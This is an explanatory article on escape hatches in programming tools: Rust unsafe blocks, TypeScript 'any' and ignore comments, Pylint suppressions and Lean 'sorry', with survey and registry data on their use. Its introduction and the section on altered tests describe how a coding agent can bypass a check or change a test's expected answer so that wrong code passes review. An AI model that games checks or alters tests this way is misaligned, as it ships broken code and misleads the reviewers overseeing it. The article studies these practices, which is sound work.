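# Optional safety checks in programming: how developers bypass them and what that predicts for AI coding agents

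## Optional checks and the ways around them

A *check* automatically examines program code without running it, and it is optional if the programmer can switch it off. Compilers, type checkers, linters and proof checkers perform most checks. An *escape hatch* is a language or tool feature that switches a check off for a specified piece of code. A check with an escape hatch gives only an *optional guarantee*, a property that holds wherever nobody has used the hatch.

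Developers have been able to bypass optional checks for decades. This matters more now that *coding agents*, AI systems that edit files, run tools and submit code changes with little human intervention, write so much software. An agent usually submits its work as a *pull request*, a proposed change that goes to review before it joins the project. When a check rejects the agent's code, the agent can fix the code or bypass the check, and a hurried reviewer may not notice which it did.

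### What each tool verifies

A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run, and it rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Most compilers enforce fairly shallow rules, but the compiler for Rust, a language for fast low-level software, also verifies memory safety. For example, it checks that the program never reads past the end of a list or uses a piece of memory after giving it back. A program that makes these errors may crash or silently corrupt its own data, and attackers have long used such errors to break into systems.

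Values in a program have types, such as number for a price and text for a surname. A type checker verifies that no line uses a value in a way its type doesn't allow, for example by multiplying a surname by three. If a developer switches the checker off, such a mistake comes to light only when the line runs, perhaps months later, while a customer is using the program.

Linters look for patterns that often accompany mistakes or poor style, such as an unused variable. Pylint, a linter for Python, has about 450 kinds of warning, according to *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). These warnings are advisory and some are wrong, so silencing one may be harmless or may hide a real problem.

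A proof checker gives the strongest guarantee of the four. The programmer writes what a program must do ("the output is in order, whatever the input") and a mathematical proof that it does so, and the tool verifies every step. Lean does this for mathematics and software, and Verus does it for Rust code. Both also allow a *proof assumption*, a statement the checker accepts without proof, which is written with `sorry` in Lean and `assume` in Verus. A single false assumption can invalidate much of what the tool has verified, because anything follows from a false statement.

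### On by default, off by default

Rust enforces memory safety by default. A programmer can opt out for certain operations with an *unsafe block*, a marked piece of code that may perform operations whose memory safety the compiler does not verify. Rust's official handbook lists five such operations, including following a raw memory address and calling a function labeled "unsafe". The compiler still applies its usual checks to everything else inside the block.

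In Python and TypeScript (JavaScript with types added), by contrast, developers choose whether to add types. O'Reilly's *Unsoundness and the any Type*, a chapter of a TypeScript manual, describes that language's type system as optional and gradual, so a team can add types to one part of a program and leave the rest alone. Linters have to be installed before they can check anything. Of 281 popular Python projects that Hu and colleagues searched, only 46 showed evidence of using Pylint, though some of the others may well run a different linter.

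An optional check can later become the default. Until March 2026, TypeScript's stricter set of type rules was off unless a project enabled it. TypeScript 6.0 turned it on by default that month (Microsoft, *Announcing TypeScript 6.0*, 2026), and TypeScript 7.0 kept it on in July (Microsoft, *Announcing TypeScript 7.0*, 2026). Projects can still turn it off by setting it to false.

The meaning of a count of escape hatches depends on whether the checks are on by default. If a Rust program has no unsafe blocks of its own, the compiler's memory checks apply to every line. A Python project with no silenced warnings may have nothing for a linter to flag, or it may never have run one.

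### One bug, three hatches

Suppose a shop's program holds three prices and a programmer asks for a fourth. Programming languages usually count from zero, so the valid positions are 0, 1 and 2, and position 3 is out of range. Here is that mistake in three languages, each time with the check switched off:

```
Rust         let prices = [5, 8, 12];
             let p = unsafe { *prices.get_unchecked(3) };

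TypeScript   const prices: any = [5, 8, 12];
             const p = prices[3];

Python       p = [5, 8, 12][3]  # pylint: disable=potential-index-error
```

If the programmer had written plain `prices[3]` in Rust, the compiler would have refused to build the program. Rust's test files show that the error message for the same fault is "this operation will panic at runtime" (that is, stop with an error), followed by the length of the list and the offending position. Wrapping plain `prices[3]` in an unsafe block would change nothing, because the block leaves that check running. To skip the check, the programmer also has to call `get_unchecked` inside the block, which fetches an item without checking the length.

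The compiler can give this early report only when the program's text fixes both the length and the position. If a customer types in the position, Rust checks it while the program runs. `get_unchecked` skips that check too. If the position is out of range, the result is undefined behavior, according to Rust's library documentation, which means there is no guarantee of what the program will do next. It might return a number from neighbouring memory and carry on.

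In TypeScript, this bug can get through because of `any`, a *dynamic type* that tells the type checker to accept every use of a value. If the programmer had declared a list of exactly three numbers, the checker would have reported that the list "has no element at index '3'", a message that TypeScript's handbook shows for a two-item list. With `any`, it reports nothing. The running program then gets JavaScript's marker for a missing value, and adding that to a bill yields "not a number". The more usual declaration, a list of numbers with no stated length, lets the bug through under the default settings even without `any`, because a type checker can only check code against what the programmer declared.

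The Python line contains a *suppression*, which is a comment, annotation or configuration entry that stops a tool from reporting a warning. Without it, Pylint would have printed "Invalid index for iterable length". The suppression removes only the early notice. Python itself still raises an error when the faulty line runs, according to the documentation for Astral's *potential-index-error (PLE0643)*, a copy of the rule in another linter. The same slip therefore halts the program in Python and produces a wrong bill in TypeScript, while in Rust the damage has no fixed limit.

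Rust also has suppressions, so it offers more than one kind of escape hatch. In another of Rust's test files, a single line at the top downgrades the out-of-range error to a warning, so the faulty program still builds. The run-time check still protects memory, so this sacrifices far less safety than `get_unchecked` does.

### Sorting the hatches

How much trouble an escape hatch can cause and how easy it is to track depend on how much code it covers, whether searching the code finds it, and whether the tool requires a reason for using it.

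| Escape hatch | Scope | Found by text search? | Reason required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust `unsafe` block | The marked block | Yes | No, though custom asks for a comment |
| TypeScript `any`, written out | One variable or value | Yes, with false hits | No |
| TypeScript `any`, supplied by the compiler | One variable or value | No | No |
| TypeScript `!` ("this value is not missing") | One expression | Poorly: the character has other uses | No |
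| TypeScript `@ts-ignore` comment | The next line | Yes | No |
| Pylint `disable` comment | A line, block, function, class or file | Yes | No |
| Configuration entry | The whole project | Only in the configuration file | No |
| Lean `sorry`, Verus `assume` | One step of a proof | Yes | No |

The case in the third row is easy to overlook because the check is off where nobody wrote `any`. TypeScript's *Everyday Types* explains that when a programmer writes no type and the compiler cannot infer one, the compiler typically uses `any`. The strict rules report many of these cases, but some library functions return `any` anyway. Configuration entries are also easy to overlook, because a count of suppressions in the code misses them. Hu and colleagues made such a count, and 26 of their 46 projects also filtered warnings through configuration files.

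An escape hatch can affect code outside the lines it marks. *Fast Summary-based Whole-program Analysis to Identify Unsafe Memory Accesses in Rust* (Zhou, Sun and Criswell, 2023) gives an example. An unsafe block passes a list with room for 10 items to a function written in C, an older language without Rust's protections. The C function wrongly changes the recorded capacity to 15. As a result, an ordinary line of safe Rust further down, outside the block, reads past the real end of the list. A `sorry` has a similar effect, since any later theorem that relies on the unproved step is not fully proved either.

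The last column shows almost no requirements. By convention, Rust programmers write a comment beginning with "SAFETY" above an unsafe operation, but Rust's handbook presents this as good style, and the compiler builds the program without it. Some teams add settings that require a reason. Without such settings, a *gatekeeper*, meaning a program outside the agent's control that accepts or refuses the agent's work by fixed rules, can easily count most hatches but cannot determine whether a given one was justified.

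### Necessary and convenient

We can distinguish two kinds of bypass by their justification. A *necessary bypass* uses an escape hatch to do something that the checked part of the language cannot express. A *convenience bypass* uses one where checked code would have worked but taken more effort.

It is sometimes easy to tell whether a bypass is necessary. Rust's standard library has a function that splits a list into two halves, both of which the program may then modify. This is sound because the halves do not overlap, but the compiler detects only two modifiable references to the same list and rejects the code. Rust's handbook states that safe Rust alone cannot implement this function, so the bypass is necessary. Hu and colleagues describe an unnecessary bypass, in which developers silenced a warning about missing documentation on 21 Python methods because they thought the methods explained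 themselves. The developers could have written the documentation, though it would have been tedious.

Like the list-splitting function, a call into a C library needs the escape hatch, because the Rust compiler cannot inspect C code and somebody has to vouch for it. Whether a program needs to make that call depends on its task. The handbook's example is C's function for absolute values, and Rust has its own. A program that has to use a particular C library needs the hatch, but one that only needs an absolute value does not. Whoever sets the task therefore partly decides whether the hatch is necessary.

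Suppressing a false alarm can also be either a necessity or a convenience. Hu and colleagues found 51 cases in student projects where a linter wrongly flagged a block of error-handling code as unnecessary because the linter's parser could not handle two newer JavaScript keywords. A student could probably have rewritten the code in an older style that the parser understood, so by the strict definition the suppression was a convenience, though a perfectly sensible one. One professional developer in the same study mentioned warnings that no single version of the code could satisfy across all the Python versions it had to support. Suppressing those warnings was a necessity. "Convenience" therefore means that the programmer had an alternative, and does not by itself imply blame.

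Speed is the hardest case. Checking that every list position is in range takes time, and Zhou and colleagues name real-time systems as a setting where such checks can be too slow. If they make a program miss a required deadline, skipping them is necessary. But often nobody has measured whether the checks slow the program down, and until someone does, skipping them looks more like convenience. In *Unsafety can be subtle*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, khim (2024) complains about a programmer who removed range checks without first finding out whether they were slowing anything down.

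The code alone doesn't show whether any of these bypasses was necessary or just convenient. Hu and colleagues looked for developers' reasons, but many of the commits (saved changes) they inspected gave none, so they wrote to 35 developers and got 11 replies. The distinction is still useful because it yields a prediction. *Task pressure*, which is anything that makes not finishing worse, such as a deadline or repeated failure, should increase convenience bypasses and leave the number of necessary ones roughly unchanged.

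### Bypasses, bugs and altered tests

Bypasses and bugs are different things, and either can occur without the other. In the shop example, asking for position 3 is the bug and using `get_unchecked` is the bypass. `get_unchecked(2)` skips the check but returns the right price. Fully checked code can still contain bugs that the checks don't cover, such as charging the second price instead of the first, which breaks no memory or type rule.

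A third workaround is to alter a test. Unlike a check, a test runs the program on an example and compares the result with an expected answer. Suppose the expected answer is a total of 25 and the program returns 20. If a programmer changes the expected answer to 20, the test still runs, but it now passes with the wrong total. This is harder to spot than an escape hatch, which normally leaves a marker in the code that a reviewer can find. An altered test looks like any other, so a reviewer will notice the change only by knowing the right answer or comparing the test with its older version.

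### Counts, densities and erosion

*Erosion* is a fall over time in the share of a program that a check still covers. People often infer it from a rising number of escape hatches, which is a mistake, since programs grow as well. Here is an invented project at two dates:

| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Escape hatches | 200 | 450 |
| Hatches per 1,000 lines | 2.0 | 1.5 |
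| Lines without the check | 1,000 | 12,200 |
| Share without the check | 1.0% | 4.1% |

The count has more than doubled, while the density, the number per thousand lines, has fallen by a quarter. Density is better for comparing projects of different sizes, and Hu and colleagues use it to express their total of 7,357 suppressions as 1.1 per 1,000 lines.

But the bottom rows show that the check covered less of the code even as density improved. In year 1, every hatch applied to five lines. By year 3, 440 hatches still did, but the other ten each switched the check off for a whole file of 1,000 lines. Density doesn't reflect this because it counts each hatch once, however many lines it applies to.

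Counting suppressions can also overstate how much coverage is lost, because some are *useless suppressions*, which currently hide no warning. Hu and colleagues give the example of a programmer who silences a warning about a badly formed name, later corrects the name, and forgets to delete the suppression comment. The comment still adds to the count, and it may hide a new warning later. Pylint can list useless suppressions, but the option is off by default.

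## Unsafe blocks in Rust: how often programmers use them and why

Unsafe blocks are easier to count than most other ways to bypass a safety check. A programmer has to write the word `unsafe` to open one, and developers typically publish shared Rust code on a single public registry, crates.io, in packages called *crates*. Since 2016, several researchers have compiled large parts of that registry and counted the unsafe code in it. It is harder to find out why programmers wrote that code, and there is less evidence about their reasons.

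### What an unsafe block permits

Evans, Campbell and Soffa (*Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?*, 2020) list five operations that Rust allows only in unsafe code. Astrauskas, Matheja and colleagues (*How Do Programmers Use Unsafe Rust?*, 2020) recorded which of these operations occurred in each function that contained unsafe code. A function can contain several, so the shares of functions containing each operation add up to more than 100%.

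| Operation | What it means | Share of functions with unsafe code |
|---|---|---|
| Call a function marked `unsafe` | The caller must meet a condition that the compiler can't verify | 89.8% |
| Follow a raw pointer | Use a memory address that the compiler doesn't keep track of | 10.3% |
| Use a changeable global variable | Two parts of the program might change it at the same moment | 5.8% |
| Read a field of a union | A union keeps values of different types in the same piece of memory | 0.3% |
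| Inline assembly | Processor instructions written by hand | 0.1% |

Programmers use unsafe blocks most often, by a wide margin, to call unsafe functions. An unsafe function relies on a condition the compiler can't check, such as a position being in range, so the caller has to open an unsafe block to call it. Rust treats every function written in another language as unsafe.

A programmer can also do the reverse and hide an unsafe block inside an ordinary function. Here is one for the shop's price list:

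```
fn price_at(prices: &[u32], i: usize) -> u32 {
    if i < prices.len() {
        unsafe { *prices.get_unchecked(i) }
    } else {
        0
    }
}
```

This function skips Rust's range check only after doing the same check itself. Callers can ask for any position without writing `unsafe`, and if the position is out of range, they get a price of 0. Such a function is called a *safe wrapper*. It is *sound* if nobody can cause undefined behavior through it without writing unsafe code themselves.

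The compiler doesn't verify soundness. If the programmer had typed `<=` instead of `<`, the program would still build, and a caller who asked for position 3 in a list of three prices would read past the end of the list, even though nothing in the caller's own code would look wrong. Astrauskas and colleagues found a real case in a support library for the compiler. Some of its functions followed any raw pointer the caller passed in but weren't marked `unsafe`, so safe code could make them follow an invalid pointer. The library's developers confirmed the bug.

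### How many crates contain unsafe code

For *Unsafe in Rust* (2016), Ozdemir wrote a compiler plugin that logs every unsafe block and function, then tried to build every crate on the registry. Evans et al. and Astrauskas et al. used the same basic approach on much larger samples. Cui, Mao et al. (2024) give a count for January 2023, and the Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* gives one for May 2024.

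| Count | Date of the code | Crates examined | Crates with unsafe code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozdemir | July 2016 | 3,638 | 29% |
| Evans and colleagues | September 2018 | 15,097 | 29% |
| Astrauskas and colleagues | January 2020 | 31,867 | 24% |
| Cui and colleagues | January 2023 | 103,516 | 21% |
| Rust Foundation | May 2024 | about 127,000 | 19% |

The share of crates with unsafe code has fallen by a third, even though their number rose from about 1,000 to about 24,000. The methods differ a little. For instance, Ozdemir counted only unsafe blocks and functions, while Astrauskas and colleagues also counted unsafe traits (a trait is a set of functions that a type promises to provide). Without traits, their figure is 21%, so the drop since 2016 is larger when both counts use the same measure. This figure is also the lower end of the 21 to 29% range that later papers often quote.

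Astrauskas and colleagues suggest two explanations for the fall. The newer crates may be mostly application code, which rarely needs unsafe operations, or a campaign in the Rust community to remove unsafe code may have worked. I found no count that distinguishes between these explanations.

Popular crates are more likely than obscure ones to contain unsafe code. Evans and colleagues found it in 52.5% of the 473 crates they examined from the roughly 500 that account for 90% of all downloads. They attribute the higher rate to popular crates' need for speed and their role in connecting Rust to C libraries.

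Most crates that use unsafe code contain little of it. In Evans and colleagues' sample, more than 90% of all crates had fewer than ten unsafe blocks. Astrauskas and colleagues measured each block by counting the simple instructions the compiler first translates it into. Three-quarters of blocks had 21 instructions or fewer. For comparison, a block that only calls an empty function twice has 12. Ozdemir found that in 90% of blocks every statement needed to be inside, so programmers were not wrapping long stretches of ordinary code in `unsafe` as a precaution.

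However, about a quarter of the crates with unsafe blocks or functions had at least a fifth of their code inside them. Astrauskas and colleagues also found 78 very large blocks, most of them generated by scripts or macros. The largest had more than 21,000 instructions. Generated code also inflates the count of unsafe functions. About 36% of functions marked `unsafe` contained no unsafe operation, and the ten crates with the most such functions were all automatically generated code for controlling small chips. The compiler warns about an unnecessary `unsafe` on a block but not on a function.

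### How unsafe code spreads through dependencies

A crate with no unsafe code of its own may still run a lot of it by calling functions in other crates. Evans and colleagues found that the average crate depended on twelve others. In their sample, 38% of crates had no unsafe code themselves but depended on a crate that did, and only 27% had none in their own code or their dependencies.

A crate can depend on another without calling its unsafe code, so the researchers also traced function calls. They marked every function containing an unsafe block as "possibly unsafe", along with every function that calls one, directly or through other functions. Some calls are resolved only while the program runs, so they computed one result assuming those calls were safe and another assuming they weren't. Between 46% and 55% of crates contained at least one possibly unsafe function. These figures already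 assume that functions in Rust's standard library are safe unless they are marked `unsafe`.

Zhou and colleagues later quoted this result as about half of all functions, but Evans and colleagues were counting crates. Zhou and colleagues' own measurements are a better guide to functions. Across twelve popular Rust programs and their libraries, an average of 41% of functions handled data that unsafe code also touches at some point, though these functions don't necessarily call unsafe code.

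The Rust Foundation reported that in May 2024, 34% of crates directly called a function in another crate that uses unsafe code. This newer figure is even narrower because it leaves out longer chains of calls, so it isn't evidence that unsafe code has become less widespread since 2018.

Programmers have little chance of noticing any of this from their own code. As *Targeted Fuzzing for Unsafe Rust Code* (2025) points out, a safe wrapper looks like any other function, and searching a project for the word `unsafe` doesn't search the crates it depends on. Some tools do search those crates, but in a survey of 160 Rust developers for *A Mixed Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (McCormack, Dougan and colleagues, 2024), 88% audited their dependencies' unsafe code only sometimes or never.

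### Why programmers use it

Evans and colleagues asked on Reddit's Rust forum why people use unsafe code. Only 20 people answered, so 5% in their results is one person. McCormack and colleagues interviewed 19 developers before their survey, and 159 of the 160 survey respondents answered the question about reasons. In both surveys, people could give more than one reason. The last column sorts the answers into necessary and convenience bypasses.

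| Reason | Evans and colleagues (20 people) | McCormack and colleagues (159 people) | Kind of bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of no safe alternative | Not an option | 77% | Necessary, if there really was none |
| Safe Rust too restrictive | 40% | Not an option | Could be either |
| Better performance | 55% | 47% | Necessary only if the program needs the speed |
| Safe version verbose or harder to write | 25% | 18% | Convenience |
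| Needed to make the code compile | 10% | Not an option | Could be either |
| Faster to write | 5% | Not an option | Convenience |

The 77% may overstate how often unsafe code is necessary, because the survey's wording was "I am not aware of a safe alternative", and there may have been one the programmer didn't know about. Of the 123 people who answered a follow-up question, 65% were certain at least most of the time that safe code couldn't have done the job, but only 14% were always certain. One interviewee admitted that there was probably a better way that they hadn't found, in which case their unsafe code was a convenience bypass, though they sincerely thought otherwise.

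Performance reasons are just as hard to classify. One interviewee was writing a library whose purpose was to convert data between formats quickly. Another had a hunch that a piece of code would run often, and conceded that this was premature optimization. Of the 76 survey respondents who answered a question about measuring the performance gain, 46% measured it at least most of the time and 36% did so sometimes or never, so it is unclear whether many of these bypasses were necessary.

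Some programmers clearly use unsafe code for convenience. One developer's chess engine had three ways of representing a piece's position and needed to convert between them. The developer could have written each conversion in safe Rust, but found it easier to reinterpret the raw bits as the new type. Another developer was using a wrapper around a C font library, whose rules about how long each object lasts were awkward to follow. They used unsafe code to tell the compiler that the objects last for the whole run of the program, which they knew to be true.

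*I wouldn't want my unsafe code to run my pacemaker* (Höltervennhoff, Klostermeyer and colleagues, 2023) reports similar findings from interviews with 26 developers. According to McCormack and colleagues' summary, 18 said they used unsafe code out of necessity, while some would use it if it saved effort. Ten wrongly believed that an unsafe block turns off all of Rust's checks, so programmers' accounts of what they needed deserve some caution.

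For *On the Dual Nature of Necessity in Use of Rust Unsafe Code* (2023), Zhang, Kundu and colleagues read 5,946 unsafe blocks from 140 popular projects and judged for themselves whether each use was necessary. McCormack and colleagues report that most of the pointer operations and unsafe calls were necessary for working with libraries in other languages. Where the unsafe code was unnecessary, the programmer either wanted speed or didn't know of the safe alternative. Deciding what is necessary still involves a judgment about speed. Zhang and colleagues classed every use of one low-level building block as unnecessary because Rust has a safe version of it, but the safe version does extra work while the program runs, which makes it too slow for some programs.

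Automatic counts also suggest that foreign code is a common reason for using unsafe Rust, though its share depends on what one counts. Ozdemir found calls to foreign functions in 30% of unsafe blocks and functions, and 12% did nothing else that was unsafe. Evans and colleagues found that 22.5% of all calls to unsafe functions went to foreign C functions, and in Astrauskas and colleagues' sample, 45% of unsafe function definitions were links to foreign code. Calls to functions that skip a run-time check, such as `get_unchecked`, are much rarer. They made up 5.9% of the unsafe calls that Astrauskas and colleagues found in unsafe blocks, and one crate for drawing windows on the screen made 4,852 of them.

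About half of surveyed programmers have used unsafe code for speed, yet the most recognizable kind of speed-up is a small part of the unsafe code on the registry. These findings are compatible because the surveys count people and the other studies count code. Someone who calls a C library a hundred times and uses unsafe code once to save typing will report both reasons. The 18% and 25% in the table are therefore the shares of programmers who admit to using unsafe code for convenience, not the shares of unsafe blocks written for that reason. The true number of such programmers may well be higher, since Rust programmers strongly prefer safe code and might be reluctant to admit taking a shortcut.

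### How well wrapping works

Rust's documentation advises programmers to use unsafe code sparingly, keep each block simple, and wrap it in safe functions. Astrauskas and colleagues tested whether programmers follow this advice. They concluded that most blocks are simple, but they couldn't call the use of unsafe code sparing, because almost a quarter of crates contain it. Programmers had made 88% of unsafe functions public. But in the crates that made all of theirs public, all but 3.7% of the functions that the researchers could classify were links to C libraries or controls for hardware, which other crates are supposed to wrap. Outside such code, then, programmers mostly do try to wrap their unsafe functions.

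On this view, Evans and colleagues' finding that half of all crates can reach unsafe code is no cause for alarm. Astrauskas and colleagues imagine two codebases, one whose developers carefully wrap all their unsafe code and one whose developers don't bother. If plenty of other code calls into both, tracing the calls gives them the same bad score. But wrappers are meant to be called, and a crate that calls a carefully tested one gives up very little safety.

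This defense depends on the wrappers being sound, but in McCormack and colleagues' survey, only 23% of those who had published a safe wrapper were always certain that Rust's type system satisfied all the wrapper's safety requirements. McCormack and colleagues also cite a study in which the overwhelming majority of 433 security vulnerabilities in Rust packages affected safe functions.

*UnsafeChecker* (2026) suggests how often wrappers fail. It ran an automatic bug finder on over 100,000 crates and checked a random sample of about 10,000 by hand. It confirmed 114 bugs in 83 crates, under 1% of the sample. That share is a minimum because the tool can't find every kind of bug.

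The other audit, *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), examined some of the most popular wrappers, including those for the encryption library OpenSSL and the database SQLite. Each crate had between 8.9 million and 1.5 billion downloads. The audit found 225 cases of undefined behavior, and test programs with no unsafe code could trigger all but 23 of them. The contrast with the random sample may partly reflect a more thorough search. It may also reflect the fact that most of these crates wrap C or C++ libraries, since McCormack and colleagues' interviewees found calls into foreign code especially hard to reason about.

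I think both sides are partly right. Wrapping unsafe code limits where memory errors can start, so a reviewer looking for the cause can begin with a few small blocks and the code they depend on. But an error can still affect programmers who have never typed `unsafe`, because they depend on every wrapper their program calls, and very few programmers check them.

### Little sign of erosion

If programmers under pressure kept adding unsafe blocks and never removed them, the counts within each crate should creep upward. Evans and colleagues checked this for the most-downloaded crates by counting again in June 2019, ten months after their first count:

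| | Same number | More | Fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe blocks | 82% of crates | 10% | 8% |
| Unsafe functions | 87% of crates | 7% | 6% |

Increases and decreases nearly cancel out, which is evidence against a steady rise in unsafe code. But ten months is a short period, and popular crates probably get more scrutiny than most. The comparison also covers only each crate's own code, so it would miss a crate whose own code stayed the same while its dependencies added unsafe blocks.

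A longer record comes from Tock, an operating system written in Rust. Its developers report in *Tock* (2026) that the amount of unsafe code in the kernel, the core of the system, held steady over a decade while the kernel grew a great deal, so the compiler now fully checks a larger share of it. They forbade unsafe code in some crates, which gave contributors a clear rule. In the crates that allowed it, however, developers kept finding new ways to use it, and many of those uses are now hard to understand and remove.

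Removing unsafe blocks seems to be rare elsewhere too. In McCormack and colleagues' survey, 88% of developers said they only sometimes or never rewrote code to get rid of them.

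## Dynamic types: opting out of type checking

Python and TypeScript programmers can often bypass the type checker by leaving out type annotations, whereas Rust programmers have to write `unsafe` to bypass the compiler's memory checks. Both Python and TypeScript use *gradual typing*, which lets checked and unchecked code share a program. *Type Hints in Python Libraries and Frameworks* (Magalhães, Petrillo and Montandon, 2026) traces the idea to Siek and Taha, who joined the two kinds of code with a rule called *consistency*.

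Two types are consistent if they match wherever neither is dynamic. Text and number are not consistent, but both are consistent with the dynamic type `any`, so text can end up in a variable meant for numbers if it first passes through an `any`.

A language could catch that piece of text by checking types again while the program runs. Nsofor and Greenman (2025) explain in *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* that this is slow. Even checking only a value's outermost layer (that it is a list, say, but not what the list contains) can double a program's running time. TypeScript and Python, like most gradually typed languages, skip these checks. Magalhães and colleagues give the example of a Python function that should join two pieces of text and print them. If someone calls it with the numbers 1 and 2, a type checker reports an error, but Python still runs the call and prints 3.

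### How one `any` spreads

In this TypeScript version of the shop's program, a programmer has stored the prices as text by mistake. Line 6 adds a delivery charge of 8.

```
1  function firstPrice() {
2    const prices: any = ["5", "8", "12"];
3    return prices[0];
4  }
5  const price = firstPrice();
6  const total = price + 8;
7  const bill: number = total;
```

| Line | Value | Type as written | Type without `: any` |
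|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | `prices` | `any` | List of text |
| 3 | Result of `firstPrice` | `any` | Text |
| 5 | `price` | `any` | Text |
| 6 | `total` | `any` | Text |
| 7 | `bill` | Number | Error: text is not a number |

The programmer wrote `any` once, on line 2. An item taken from an `any` value is also `any`, and since line 1 doesn't state the function's return type, the compiler infers `any` for that too. The value leaves the function on line 5. On line 6, JavaScript joins text and a number instead of adding them, so "5" and 8 make "58". The checker permits that line with or without `any`. Without `any`, it would have reported the mistake on line 7, where the result goes into a number variable. But it allows an `any` value there, so the customer is billed 58 instead of 13.

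No `any` appears after line 7, but the error remains. The checker treats `bill` as a number and accepts every operation that numbers support. For example, it accepts `bill.toFixed(2)`, which formats a number with two decimal places, but the call crashes the program because `bill` holds text, which has no such operation. Lines 5 to 7 could be in another file, written by someone who has never used `any`.

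The programmer could have contained the problem by declaring the function's return type. If line 1 declared that `firstPrice` returns text, the `any` would not spread past line 3, and the checker would again report the error on line 7. However, the checker would also accept line 1 if it wrongly declared that the function returns a number.

### Five ways past the type checker

TypeScript programmers have several alternatives to writing `any`, and they affect the rest of the program differently.

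| Escape hatch | Example | Effect on later lines |
|---|---|---|
| `any` written by hand | `let p: any = x` | The checker accepts every use of `p` |
| `any` inferred by the compiler | `function f(p) { ... }` | The same as when written by hand |
| Type assertion | `x as number` | The checker treats the value as a number |
| Non-null assertion | `x!` | The checker assumes the value isn't missing, but still checks its type |
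| Comment that ignores an error | `// @ts-ignore` | Declared types stay as they were |

Suppose the programmer deletes `: any` from line 2, and the checker now reports the error on line 7. A `@ts-ignore` comment above that line hides the error, and the checker still treats `bill` as a number. A plain assertion, `total as number`, doesn't work, because the checker rejects assertions between types that have nothing in common. Asserting twice, `total as unknown as number`, gets around this. A non-null assertion, `total!`, doesn't remove the error, since it only rules out a missing value.

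With the comment or the double assertion, the checker still checks later lines, but against the wrong type. It may report an error in correct code, such as a line that treats `bill` as text. An `any` produces no such errors, so it is the easiest of these mistakes to miss. Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, found that coding agents add `any` more often than people do.

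Inferred `any` is probably more common than written `any`, at least in Python, which spells it `Any`. Nsofor and Greenman found 28,478 occurrences of `Any` in 221 projects that use the type checker mypy. They also ran a mypy utility that writes out the types in each file and fills in many of the missing ones with `Any`. Its output had 318,564 lines containing `Any`. The gap is large, although the first figure counts occurrences and the second counts lines, some of which are duplicates.

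### Is code with more `any` worse?

In *To Type or Not to Type?*, Bogner and Merkel (2022) compared 299 JavaScript and 305 TypeScript applications from GitHub, totaling 16 million lines of code. They measured code smells (patterns that suggest code will be hard to maintain), cognitive complexity (a score for how hard code is to follow), the share of commits that fixed a bug, and how long bug reports stayed open. For the TypeScript projects, they also used a linter rule to count every explicit `any`, and found about one per 100 lines in the average project.

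| Measure (average per project) | JavaScript | TypeScript | Correlation with density of `any` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells per 1,000 lines | 25.5 | 13.4 | 0.26 |
| Cognitive complexity per 1,000 lines | 322 | 90 | 0.19 |
| Commits that fixed a bug | 12.6% | 20.6% | None (−0.04) |
| Days to resolve a bug | 31.9 | 33.0 | 0.17 |

The last column shows how closely the ranking of TypeScript projects by density of `any` matches their ranking by each measure. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. A correlation of 0.26 is weak, since one ranking accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. Projects that used `any` more densely had slightly more code smells, their code was slightly harder to follow and their bugs took slightly longer to fix, but bug fixes weren't more frequent.

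These correlations don't show that `any` causes the problems. Bogner and Merkel couldn't control for developers' experience, and inexperienced developers may write both more `any` and messier code. Tangled code may also lead developers to use `any`, because it is harder to describe with precise types. Migration from JavaScript to TypeScript could produce a correlation too, even if `any` were harmless. A half-migrated project is likely to have many temporary `any` types along with old code first written in JavaScript, and the JavaScript projects had nearly twice as many smells as the TypeScript ones.

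`any` may still be harmful despite the lack of a link between its use and bug fixes. A high share of bug-fix commits may mean that a project has many bugs or that its developers are good at finding and recording them. The count of `any` types also leaves out those the compiler infers, so a project with few hand-written ones may still have a lot of unchecked code.

Experiments that change only the types give better evidence about cause. Researchers take bugs that developers have already fixed, add types to the faulty code and see whether a checker reports the problem. Nsofor and Greenman summarize three such experiments. Gao and colleagues tested 400 JavaScript bugs and Khan and colleagues tested 400 Python bugs, and both concluded that types could have caught at least 15%. Xu and colleagues tested only 40 Python bugs. Checkers found 35% of them in the original code and 72% after the researchers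 added types.

Unchecked code lets through some bugs that a type checker would catch, though the share varies a lot between samples. The experiments may understate the benefit of type checking, because a type error that a developer fixes before committing never becomes a recorded bug. But they mostly test code with no types at all, so they don't measure the harm from a single `any` in code that is otherwise well typed.

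### How much Python code has types

Python developers state types in *annotations*, also called type hints. Early counts of annotations, by Rak-amnouykit and colleagues (2020) and by Di Grazia and Pradel (*The Evolution of Type Annotations in Python*, 2022), covered all kinds of projects on GitHub. Two newer studies, by Magalhães and colleagues and by Asare and Nadi (*How do third-party Python libraries use type annotations?*, 2026), cover only libraries, which are packages of code for other programs to use.

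| Study | Code examined | Projects with at least one annotation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rak-amnouykit and colleagues | 70,826 GitHub projects | 4% | Not given |
| Di Grazia and Pradel | 9,655 GitHub projects | 7% | Under 10% of possible places, in projects with annotations |
| Asare and Nadi | 11,021 libraries | 83% | Median 20% of functions, in libraries with annotations |
| Magalhães and colleagues | 152 popular libraries | 91% | Median 14% of parameters, results and variables |

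The jump from 7% to 83% mostly reflects who wrote the code rather than growth over time. Library developers have more reason to add types than someone writing a script for personal use. The coverage figures aren't comparable either. Asare and Nadi count a function as typed only if all its parameters and result have types, while Magalhães and colleagues also count local variables, which developers rarely annotate.

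Even when annotation coverage is low, a checker can infer many of the missing types. Magalhães and colleagues ran the type checker Pyright on the libraries they studied, and it inferred a type in 93% of the places that developers had left blank. Mypy, by contrast, treats unannotated positions as `Any` by default, and Pyre reports errors only in functions with at least one annotation, according to *PyTy* (Chow, Di Grazia and Pradel, 2024). How much of a project is unchecked therefore depends on which checker its developers run.

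Developers also tend to put annotations where they are most useful. In the 86 libraries with at least 10% coverage, median coverage was 46% for function parameters and 36% for results, but only 6% for variables. As with `firstPrice`, a precise type on a function's result stops an `Any` inside the function from reaching the rest of the program.

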